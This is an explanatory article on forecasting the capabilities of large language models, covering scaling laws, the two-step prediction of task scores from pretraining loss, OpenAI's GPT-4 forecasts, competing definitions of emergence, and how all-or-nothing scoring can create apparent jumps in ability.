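# Forecasting emergent capabilities of large AI models when the relevant variables are not all known

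## What is being forecast, and from which variables

Forecasting the capabilities of a large AI model means estimating, before it is trained, what it will be able to do. Most of the work concerns large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers want forecasts because building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the field. Governments and safety researchers want them because some abilities, such as finding and exploiting security flaws in software, call for safeguards that take time to prepare. Developers can forecast fairly accurately how well a planned model will predict text, but they have much more trouble forecasting which new tasks it will be able to do.

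### How developers train and test a language model

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. The largest version of GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion of them. The parameters start out random. In a first stage called pretraining, developers run a huge quantity of text through the network, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters so that the actual next token would get a higher probability in a similar context. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) compares this to autocomplete. Compute is the amount of arithmetic that pretraining takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs).

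Pretraining loss is the model's average error at this guessing game, usually on text held back from training:

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(tokenᵢ | the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better prediction. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 (using natural logarithms), and one that always gives it a probability of one tenth has a loss of 2.30.

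In post-training, developers train a pretrained network further on examples of good answers or reward it for answers that people or automatic checks approve. They may also connect it to tools, and may let it work through a problem at length before it answers, which takes extra compute at the time of use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from compute at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. A forecast based only on pretraining therefore leaves out a growing share of what makes a model capable.

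Researchers test what a model can do with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The result is a task score, such as the share of correct answers. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, has multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and guessing gets about 25% of them right. A benchmark score is sometimes a poor measure of the ability it is meant to represent. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) borrows the term "construct validity" from psychology, where it refers to whether a test measures what it claims to measure. A test of three-digit sums measures the skill of adding three-digit numbers almost directly, while a multiple-choice law exam is a much less direct measure of the ability to practice law.

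### A predictable average and unpredictable parts

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to smaller models, that gives loss or score as a function of scale. These formulas predict loss very well. Bowman describes how OpenAI predicted a key overall measure of GPT-4's performance from small models that together used about 0.1% as much compute.

Particular abilities have improved with scale far less predictably than loss has. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) called this combination paradoxical in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter model was right 8% of the time and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%. A curve fitted to the small models' scores would have been nearly flat, and extending it would have missed this rise. DeepMind's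 Gopher models scored under 30% on MMLU at every size below 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion.

Ganguli and colleagues point out that any one task is a tiny part of everything a model predicts, so performance on it can change abruptly while the overall loss falls smoothly, just as the weather on a given day varies more than the average for the season. Suppose that answers to three-digit sums make up one token in a million of the test text, and that a larger model cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to nearly 0. The overall loss falls by about 0.000005, too small a change to notice on a graph, even though the model has gone from very bad at these sums to good at them. A forecaster cannot use this argument to predict which task will change next, or at what scale, and Ganguli and colleagues say that the timing and the cause are unclear.

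Abrupt rises are only one of the patterns a forecaster must consider. Bowman reproduces a breakdown of 202 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. Average performance rises with scale, but performance on individual tasks can rise gradually or abruptly, stay level, fall, or fluctuate.

### What "emergent" means

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) found this to be the most used definition in the academic literature. On a graph of score against scale, the score stays near chance up to some threshold and then climbs well above chance. One example from the 2022 paper is a BIG-Bench arithmetic test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication.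 GPT-3's score stays close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rises sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, the compute used to train the 13-billion-parameter model.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the short definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the paper relies on both. Read literally, the definition would cover a professional basketball player's skills, which the player lacked at age five. Unpredictability is the part that matters for forecasting, so an emergent capability here means an ability that is absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and not predictable by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. Whether an ability is emergent therefore depends on the score and the method of extrapolation. With a better method, or a score that rises more evenly, an ability can stop being emergent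 without any change in the models. Some researchers attribute many of the jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) includes a similar dependence in its theory by defining emergence for a sequence of models and a specified observable.

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley whose work Wei and colleagues drew on, uses "emergence" more broadly, for qualitative changes that arise from quantitative growth, whether sharp or gradual. His definition covers both the nuclear reaction that starts at once when enough uranium is packed densely enough and the division of labour that develops gradually as a settlement grows. He concludes that forecasters should expect trends to break.

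Physicists and biologists use "emergence" in an older and stricter sense, and Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that most claims of emergence in language models do not meet it. Their standard example is a fluid. One could describe it by the position and momentum of every molecule, but an engineer can predict its behaviour from a few bulk quantities, such as pressure and total mass. On their account, emergence requires at least this kind of coarse-grained description, a small set of variables that predicts the system's behaviour without the microscopic detail. An abrupt change is neither necessary nor sufficient, since a computer program that works only once its last line is in place also improves abruptly, and nobody would call that emergence.

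So they want evidence from inside the network, such as a compressed internal representation that the network uses or a reorganisation of the network as it grows. They discuss a model trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, inside which researchers found what looked like a representation of the board. They are cautious even about this case, because a later study described that representation as a large collection of rules of thumb. They add that a language model has absorbed enormous amounts of human text, so an impressive answer may reflect what was in that text. Berti and colleagues adopt the stricter test and report that most of the 137 abilities catalogued by Wei and colleagues have not been tested against it.

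Sources disagree about whether the abilities of large language models are emergent. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) argues that they are, in the same sense as phenomena in physics, chemistry and biology, because they arise from the cooperation of many simple units and nobody can derive them from the behaviour of single neurons. CSET's claim is almost as strong, but uses the older sense of the word. It argues that developers design only the network's structure and its training algorithm, so everything the trained network can do is emergent. The disagreement is largely about whether a whole is emergent whenever it is hard to derive from its parts, or only when someone has also found a simpler description that can replace the description of the parts.

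A forecaster can leave that question open, because a rise from 8% to 80% needs predicting whatever one calls it. Krakauer and colleagues also make a point that bears directly on forecasts. A physicist freezing water varies one number, the temperature. "Scale" is also plotted as one number, but it stands for an enormous body of interdependent text and billions of interdependent parameters.

### Score as a function of listed and omitted variables

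A simple notation keeps track of this:

score = f(x, u)

x stands for the input variables, the fixed list of quantities used to compute a forecast, typically ones such as parameters, training tokens, compute, loss or release date. u stands for the omitted variables, which are everything else that affects the ability, including the quality of the training text, the post-training, the wording of the question, the tools, and the random choices made at the start of training. The function f is the true relation between all of these variables and the score, which nobody fully knows.

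The forecaster fits a curve to the x and score of each past model. That curve approximates the average of f(x, u) over the values of u that occurred with each x. It will work for the next model if u stays roughly the same or keeps changing with x in the same way. If u changes in some other way, the forecast will be wrong, and more data from models like the past ones will not correct it.

Two comparisons from Wei and colleagues show why the list of input variables matters. Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, and Chinchilla, also from DeepMind, with 70 billion, both score well above chance on MMLU. If parameters are the only input variable, the ability seems to arrive at two sizes a factor of four apart. Adding compute removes the discrepancy, because the two models used about the same amount, which implies that Chinchilla processed roughly four times as much text. On the arithmetic test,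 a discrepancy remains even when compute is included. The performance of LaMDA, a Google model, starts to rise sharply at about 10²³ FLOPs, five times the figure for GPT-3. The spacing between the models that researchers happened to train may account for part of that gap, and something in u may account for the rest. Wei and colleagues warn that the threshold for an ability is not fixed and that better data may lower it.

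### Three questions and three kinds of ignorance

People who ask for a capability forecast may want to know when a named ability will arrive, how strong it will be, or which unnamed abilities will appear. Forecasting when an ability will arrive means estimating the x at which the score crosses some threshold, and then the date at which developers will reach that x. Forecasting its strength means estimating the score at a given x. An ability can count as having arrived while its score is still low. Wei and colleagues list three-digit addition and subtraction as emerging in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters. A forecaster who had named that size would have been right about the arrival, even though the model still got more than nine in ten additions wrong.

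The forecaster may also be ignorant in different ways, and the remedies differ. The mildest case is uncertainty about the values of variables already on the list. For example, everyone agrees that compute matters, but the forecaster may not know how much a company will spend on it next year. CSET treats this as a question of economics, separate from the scientific question of what a model of known scale will be able to do. Outsiders are uncertain about such values even for existing models, since developers publish little about how they build the most advanced ones. The forecaster can put a range on x and work out the corresponding range of scores, which may be very wide where f is steep. On three-digit addition, a range of 13 to 175 billion parameters corresponded to scores from 8% to 80%.

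It is a worse problem when a relevant variable is missing from the list, because the error range computed from x doesn't account for it. The classic case is chain-of-thought prompting, asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Bowman recounts that researchers did not discover GPT-3's capacity for it until several months after the model's broad public release. The parameters, training text and compute had not changed, but scores on hard problems went up.

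Nor can a developer always discover a missing variable by experimenting on small models. In the results that Wei and colleagues collected, chain-of-thought prompting beat ordinary prompting only from about 10²³ training FLOPs upward. Further training on written instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and helped only at around 100 billion. Someone who had tried either technique on a small model would have crossed it off the list. (Another group soon got instruction-following out of smaller models of a different design, so that threshold depended on u as well.)

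Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake and attribute a failure to u when increasing x would fix it. Word in Context tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance on it when given a single worked example, and GPT-3's developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters, without the major architectural changes they had proposed.

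We know least about abilities that nobody has named or tested. They have no score to fit to x, so adding variables does not help. Ganguli and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that language models accept any text as input, so whole areas of competence can stay unknown until somebody happens to type the right thing. For example, the makers of the video game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found inputs that got it to discuss any subject. GPT-3's ability to learn a practical task from a handful of examples in the prompt also seems to have been discovered only after training had finished. Bowman considers this ability one of the two behaviours that made GPT-3 the first modern language model. Forecasting such abilities requires a starting point other than a curve of scores, such as a count of how often earlier models turned out to have abilities that nobody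 had thought to test.

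## From model size and data to loss, and from loss to task scores

Most forecasts of a task score from training inputs have two steps. The forecaster uses a planned model's number of parameters and amount of training text to estimate its pretraining loss, then estimates the task score from that loss. Estimating loss first helps because a small model's loss is informative even when its score on a hard test is no better than chance.

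### Step one: loss from parameters and data

The usual formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind popularised in 2022, is

L(p, d) = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ

Here p is the number of parameters and d the number of training tokens. The forecaster fits the other five quantities to the losses of smaller models. ε is the irreducible loss, which no model can eliminate because text is never fully predictable. For example, "she opened the" could be followed by "door" or "letter". The term ζ/p^ι is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and η/d^κ is the extra loss from training on too little text. ζ and η set the size of these two terms, and the exponents ι and κ set how fast they shrink as p and d grow.

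Suppose, as a made-up example, that ε is 1.8, a model's parameter penalty is 0.2, its data penalty is 0.4, and both exponents are 0.3. The loss is then 2.4. Ten times as many parameters would halve the parameter penalty, because 10^0.3 is about 2, and lower the loss to 2.3. Training on ten times as much text as well would halve the data penalty and lower the loss to 2.1. Without more text, adding parameters could never bring the loss below 2.2, the sum of ε and the original data penalty.

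Training takes about 6pd floating-point operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget c must choose between more parameters and more text. Substituting d = c/(6p) into the formula and minimising over p gives the best split, with p growing as c^(κ/(ι+κ)) and d as c^(ι/(ι+κ)). The reducible loss, the part above ε, then falls as c^(−ικ/(ι+κ)). If ι and κ are both 0.3, parameters and text should grow at the same rate, and halving the reducible loss takes a hundred times the compute.

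Researchers initially got the exponents wrong. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that parameters should grow much faster than data. As a result, early language models were trained on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow together. Later work traced the disagreement to differences in method, such as which parameters to count and how carefully to tune the small models.

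Developers now often train a smaller model on far more text than would minimise loss for the compute spent, because smaller models cost less to run. Chinchilla was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and Meta's LLaMA-2 7B on 290. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) tested whether the loss formula still holds for such models. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of web text, using between 5 and 640 tokens per parameter. They predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens to within 0.7%, from small runs that together took 300 times less compute. Their prediction for the 6.9-billion-parameter model was equally close.

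The formula became unreliable at 5 tokens per parameter. For models trained on C4, a filtered collection of English web pages, it often missed losses on computer code by a wide margin, although losses on German text scaled predictably. So even in step one, the forecast is specific to the pairing of training text and test text.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the GPT-4 forecast mentioned earlier. OpenAI predicted loss from compute alone, using the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where c is the irreducible loss and b is negative. It fitted the formula to models trained in the same way as GPT-4, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training text. It made the prediction shortly after the training run began, without using partial results from the run. OpenAI reported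 that the prediction was highly accurate. Outsiders could not repeat the forecast because OpenAI did not publish the model's size, training compute or data.

OpenAI also forecast a task score, the pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. This time it went straight from compute to score:

−E[log(pass rate)] = α · C^(−k)

The left side is an average over problems, and α and k are positive constants. OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were close for five groups, but GPT-4 did somewhat worse than predicted on the easiest group.

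The forecast was tested out of sample, over a much wider range of compute than most later studies have attempted, but the choice of problems made the test easier. A pass rate near zero is almost impossible to estimate, so OpenAI restricted the formula to problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. The method could therefore forecast only abilities that the small models already had in weak form, not performance on problems that none of them ever solved.

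The same report describes a trend that reversed on Hindsight Neglect, a task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, which was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The task asks whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, regardless of the outcome. Accuracy had been falling as OpenAI's models grew but rose with GPT-4, so extending the earlier curve would have predicted the wrong direction. OpenAI conceded that some capabilities remained hard to predict, and said it planned to register forecasts for a range of them before future large training runs.

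### Step two: a task score from loss

Gadre and colleagues took the route through loss. They plotted their models' average error rate on a set of tests against loss on C4, saw an exponential curve, and fitted

Err(L) = m − k · exp(−γL)

Err is the share of wrong answers, and m, k and γ come from the fit. When the loss is very high, the exponential is close to zero and the error is close to its maximum, m. As the loss falls, the exponential grows and the error drops. Since the loss cannot fall below ε, the formula implies a lowest possible error, m − k · exp(−γε). Putting the loss predicted in step one into this curve gives the forecast score.

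For models with 6.9 billion parameters, the figures below give the gap between the predicted and the true error rate, as a percentage of the true rate.

| Test | Trained on C4 | Trained on RedPajama | Trained on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 28.96% | 5.21% | 26.06% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 15.01% | 14.39% | 16.55% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 16.80% | 8.44% | 1.92% |
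| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 79.58% | 25.73% | 81.96% |
| Average of 17 tests | 0.14% | 0.05% | 2.94% |

A miss of 80% is very large. If a model actually gets 30% of the questions wrong, the forecast would have been either 54% or 6%.

The average is easier to predict because one test may improve earlier than the common curve and another later, and many of these departures cancel. If 17 tests departed from the curve independently and by similar amounts, their average would depart from it by only about a quarter as much (1/√17). Averaging does not remove departures that all the tests share, or errors from a badly fitted curve. When Gadre and colleagues left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the second fit, the prediction error for the RedPajama average rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. The result depends so heavily on one fitted model that some of its precision was probably luck.

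The choice of tests also helped the predictions. Gadre and colleagues started from 46 tests and kept the 17 on which at least one model with 154 million parameters beat chance by ten points or more. They wanted to measure signal instead of noise, and they report that adding tests such as MMLU does not overturn their results. But the filter removes the tests on which an ability might be absent in small models and present in large ones. Averaging the scores also dilutes any jumps that remain. If one test out of 17 went from 0% to 80% correct, the average would rise by less than five points.

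According to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), scores on single multiple-choice tests are hard to predict because they also depend on how much probability the model gives to the wrong options. Loss on the right answer does not measure this.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) argue in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that predicting loss first and then scores compounds the errors of both steps, and that predicting scores directly from compute is simpler and more accurate. Their formula is −log Q = A/C^α, where C is compute and Q is the share of correct answers, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero. It has nearly the same shape as OpenAI's formula for HumanEval. They ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion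 parameters, fitted the formula to the smaller runs, and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across 12 benchmarks, the predictions missed by about 2 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.5 on a science test to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems.

These are good forecasts of single tasks, and they count against the view that only averages are predictable. But their conditions are strict. The data mixture and the ratio of tokens to parameters stay fixed, although a longer version of the formula allows the ratio to vary. The forecasts also extrapolate by only a factor of 6.7 in compute, compared with OpenAI's factor of a thousand. Krajewski and colleagues fit the formula only to runs that score at least five points above chance, because weaker results are too noisy. Like OpenAI and Gadre and colleagues, they forecast how an ability grows once it has appeared.

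### Abilities that start at a particular loss

Pretraining loss does not obviously determine task scores. A model's probability of giving the right answer to a question is exp(−ℓ), where ℓ is its loss on that answer. Pretraining loss is an average over a body of text, and exam answers make up so little of that text that two models could have the same pretraining loss but very different values of ℓ.

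Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested whether this happens. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, using the same architecture, tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and mixture of English and Chinese text. They trained three of these, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested checkpoints (copies saved during training) on 12 tasks. When they plotted score against loss, the three sizes fell on a single curve for each task. So did 28 smaller models trained separately on different amounts of text. At a given loss, a small model trained on more text scored the same as a large model trained on less.

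On eight tasks, including HellaSwag and a trivia quiz, scores rose steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, the Chinese exam collection C-Eval, and GSM8K in English and in Chinese, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and only then improved. These four tests share a threshold even though they differ in language, subject and answer format. Du and colleagues suspect that they differ from the other eight in difficulty. The thresholds also appeared with graded scores that give credit for partial progress, which is relevant to the dispute over whether all-or-nothing scoring creates such jumps.

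They propose to define emergence by loss: an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Write L* for the threshold. The score above chance is then some function of L when L is below L*, and zero otherwise. Combining this with the loss formula gives the number of parameters at which the ability should appear:

p* = [ζ / (L* − ε − η/d^κ)]^(1/ι)

Du and colleagues derive the version with a fixed number of tokens. The required size depends on how much text the model reads, as the comparison of Gopher with Chinchilla suggested. If the denominator is zero or negative, no size is large enough. In the made-up example above, adding parameters without more text could never push the loss below 2.2, so the model would never gain an ability with a threshold of 2.2.

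Predicting task scores from loss helps forecasters because one variable replaces several, but it does not solve the problem of emergence. Du and colleagues know that the threshold is about 2.2 because some of their models crossed it. Scores at higher losses were flat and gave no sign that the threshold would be 2.2 rather than 2.0 or 1.7. They acknowledge that one cannot predict all abilities by extrapolating from models with higher loss, and that further thresholds may or may not exist at lower losses. The figure of 2.2 is also specific to their text and tokenizer. Losses on different training texts are not directly comparable, so another laboratory cannot assume that its own models will have the same threshold.

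### Equal loss on different training text

Du and colleagues kept the training text fixed and so could not find out what happens when it changes. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, changed one ingredient at a time. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints and measured two losses for each, one on general text held back from training (the validation text) and one on the correct answers to test questions. The two losses followed a shifted power law:

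task loss ≈ K · (validation loss − E₁)^s + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses such models could reach on the two kinds of text, and K and s are fitted. Changing the pretraining text moved the curve a long way. Changing the model's size, the length of text it processes at once, the learning rate or the learning schedule did not move it, and changing the tokenizer moved it slightly. Replacing a Llama model, which uses the same transformer design as most chatbots, with a Mamba model, which uses a quite different one, had little effect.

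For example, two of their Llama models each have 417 million parameters and were trained on about 8 billion tokens, one from C4 and the other from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational value. Both have an average loss of 3.58 over five validation texts. On the correct answers to MMLU questions, however, the C4 model has a loss of 5.33 and the FineWeb-Edu model 2.24. On HellaSwag, which asks how everyday situations continue, the C4 model has a slightly lower loss, 2.95 against 3.02. A forecaster who knew only the models' size, amount of training data and average loss would have expected the same result from both on MMLU.

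Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that models trained on the same data with similar losses will perform similarly on the tests. Their evidence supports this as an approximation. A Mamba and a Llama model trained on FineWeb-Edu both have a loss of 2.90 on that text, but 5.27 and 5.73 on the answers to ARC-Easy. They also measure ability by loss on the correct answer, not by the share of questions answered correctly. One of their Mamba models fits the law well on ARC-Challenge, a harder science test, without ever beating chance on it. The possible exceptions they name among training methods are weight tying, in which a network uses the same parameters to read and predict tokens, and growing a network layer by layer during training.

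Comparing models trained on different texts requires a common validation text, and the choice of that text also affects the comparison. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed the models of Gadre and colleagues, comparing those trained on C4 with those trained on RedPajama. When loss is measured on C4, the two groups follow the same curve on HellaSwag. When loss is measured on a collection of code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seem to score far higher at the same loss. This is probably because RedPajama contains much more code, so its models have a lower loss on code than C4 models with the same skill in everyday language. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models look better than the C4 models when loss is measured on C4, but worse when it is measured on code.

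They also re-examined all 46 tests from which Gadre and colleagues had picked 17. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, were too noisy to interpret, had no trend, or stayed flat and then rose suddenly. The pattern for a given task also sometimes differed between studies. CommonsenseQA scores went up and down in the data of Gadre and colleagues but followed a clean curve in a second project, which used more answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, had no visible trend in that second project because its models covered too narrow a range of losses to show one.

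Lourie, Hu and Cho acknowledge that they reused models from two projects, which may share biases, and they claim only that such laws are unreliable "under current practice". The 39% figure is also not a reliable estimate of the share of all abilities that can be forecast, because the largest models in the set had 6.9 billion parameters and many of the 46 tests were too hard for the small ones. A wider range of models might turn some of the flat or noisy curves into regular ones and reveal breaks in others. The figure does show that forecasters cannot assume a smooth relation between loss and score on a new task.

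### How poor tuning hides a scaling law

Some of the irregularity may come from how researchers train small models. Before training, a developer has to choose hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters. Lourie and Cho returned to the subject in 2026 with colleagues at Meta, this time studying step one. They fitted the loss formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with 268 million, about eight times the largest size in the fit. They varied how many combinations of hyperparameters they tried at each size. With 4 combinations, no scaling law was visible, and with 16 they could not estimate one reliably. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate.

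Small models need this much searching because few settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Hyperparameters are thus an omitted variable whose effect changes with scale. A researcher who tries only a few combinations will probably underestimate how well the smallest models can perform, so the fitted curve may be too steep and exaggerate the benefit of extra size. Other choices mattered less than researchers had feared. Every way of counting parameters gave a usable law, although gradually lowering the learning rate during training made the law much more precise.

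This result is encouraging for step one but doesn't change the findings on step two, because a well-tuned law for loss still has to be turned into a task score. However, Lourie and colleagues point out that laws for task scores inherit the tuning difficulties of laws for loss and add more. Gadre and colleagues had tuned their models carefully only at about 20 tokens per parameter and reused those settings everywhere else. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might become regular after a full search over settings. Lourie and colleagues didn't rerun the 46 tests that way in either of their two papers, so the number is unknown.

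Tuning does not make long extrapolation safe either. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times to independent samples of 128 runs. The fits agreed closely near the data but diverged further out, mainly because the estimates of ε varied widely. ε is hard to estimate from small models because the two penalties dominate their loss, but it makes up most of the loss at very large scales, where the penalties have shrunk.

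The same paper compares two transformer designs. One puts the normalization layers, which rescale the signals passing through the network, before each block of computation, and the other puts them after. Most designers now put them before. When Lourie and colleagues estimated a separate ε for each design, placing the layers after the blocks appeared to do better at scales beyond those they had tested. When they assumed one common ε, placing them before stayed ahead. The same training runs therefore supported opposite forecasts, depending on an assumption that could not be tested with those runs. Lourie and colleagues prefer to trust the comparison at scales close to those they tested, where placing the layers before the blocks did better and was also easier to tune.

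### When loss can stand in for the other variables

The two-step forecast assumes that f(x, u) from the previous section depends only on loss, so that parameters, tokens, architecture and tuning affect the score only by changing the loss. The evidence for this is fairly good for models trained on the same text. Du and colleagues found support for it across model sizes and amounts of training, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues across architectures. Lourie and colleagues found the same when they plotted test scores against loss for both placements of the normalization layers. But the relationship between loss and score does not hold when the data mixture changes, which Lourie and colleagues call perhaps the most important limitation of their method.

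Post-training also breaks the link between pretraining loss and task scores. It can shift scores substantially without any change in pretraining compute (*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, 2026), and so without any change in pretraining loss. The size of the effect depends on the test. In 2023, when post-training contributed less to what models could do than it does now, OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training.

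Even with the data fixed, average loss leaves out how the loss is spread over tokens. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that, of two models with the same average loss, one can be mediocre everywhere and the other excellent on some text and poor on the rest. They trained a small neural network to forecast scores on 66 tasks from the individual token losses and the scores observed so far. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curves that predict scores from average loss. Those curves had an advantage, since Hu and colleagues gave them the true future loss instead of a predicted one. Even so, their error was about four times as high on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar ones.

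On eight of the ten benchmarks for which Hu and colleagues list results, a version of the network given only past scores made more accurate forecasts than a version also given the average loss. But the method needs data from the first fifth of the training run it is forecasting, so it can help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but not whether to prepare safeguards before the run starts.

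If loss determined every ability exactly, a developer choosing between two designs trained on the same text could ignore task scores. Both designs would have the same abilities at a loss of 2.0, so the developer could choose the one that reached 2.0 at lower cost. Lourie and colleagues recommend loss for this kind of comparison. Forecasting what those abilities are, however, would still require task scores from models that had already reached 2.0. If the planned model would be the first to reach it, no such scores exist, and even an accurate forecast of its loss is not enough to predict which abilities it will have.

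## How the choice of score can create or hide a jump

How researchers score small models' answers partly determines whether extrapolating from those models would have missed an ability. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of score produces many of the reported jumps in ability. On their account, models get steadily better at predicting each token as they grow, but an all-or-nothing score makes this improvement look like a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise.

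### Ten correct tokens in a row

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability q, and its errors are independent, it earns the point with probability q¹⁰. The table shows four hypothetical models of increasing size.

| Chance of getting a token right | Loss per token | Average wrong tokens per answer | Chance of a fully correct answer | Chance of no success in 100 questions |
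|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 3 | 3% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% | practically 0 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 74% | practically 0 |

From the first model to the second, the error rate per token falls by 40%, but the chance of a fully correct answer rises by only about 3 points. From the second to the third, that chance rises by 32 points. If the answer were a single token, the four models' scores would rise without a jump, from 50% to 70%, 90% and 97%.

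Small tests make the flat stretch look even flatter. The first model gets one answer in a thousand right, so it will get none right on a 100-question test about nine times in ten. A researcher who sees this may conclude that the model lacks the ability. The same model would get about ten right on a test of 10,000 questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to scale by assuming that the loss per token falls as a power of model size. For an answer of n tokens, this gives

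accuracy ≈ exp(−n · (c/p)^a)

where p is the number of parameters, as in the previous section, and c and a are positive constants. They acknowledge that a model's errors on neighbouring tokens are not really independent, and claim only that the resulting curves look like the published ones. They also mention a third cause of apparent jumps. Developers train few very large models, so the steep part of the curve may contain only one or two points.

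### Marking the same answers differently

To test the argument, Schaeffer and colleagues had four GPT-3 models, which OpenAI let outsiders query, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. The models ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When the researchers marked answers as right or wrong, performance on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump. They then marked the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to reach the right answer. By that score, the models improved smoothly with size. When the researchers returned to right-or-wrong marking with many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy fell as answers got longer, roughly as the formula implies.

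For other model families they relied mostly on published results from BIG-Bench, whose creators had proposed two measures of how a task score changes with scale. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* gives the formulas in its 2025 account of these measures. Put a family's scores in order of model size, and let I be the gap between the highest and lowest score, with a minus sign if the lowest belongs to the larger model. A step is the change in score from one model to the next. Then

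linearity = I / √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = I / √(median of the squared steps)

Scores of 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 give a value of 4 for both linearity and breakthroughness. Scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 60 contain one step of 57, which raises the mean squared step but leaves the median step at 1, so linearity drops to about 2 and breakthroughness rises to 60. According to Berti and colleagues, tasks with high breakthroughness included detecting figures of speech and identifying chemical elements.

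Both measures require the largest model's score, so neither is a forecast. Breakthroughness can also be high when scores rise very little. For example, scores of 25.0, 25.1, 25.2, 25.3 and 28.0 give a value of 30, although the total rise is only three points and could be noise. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore treat a high value as only a hint of emergence.

At most 5 of the 39 preferred scores for BIG-Bench tasks showed such hints for any task and model family. Schaeffer and colleagues also checked a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper on emergence, had compiled by hand. More than 92% of the entries used either exact string match, which requires the answer to be identical to the target, or multiple-choice grade, which gives a point if the model assigns the right option the highest probability. The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing what share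 of all BIG-Bench results use those two scores.

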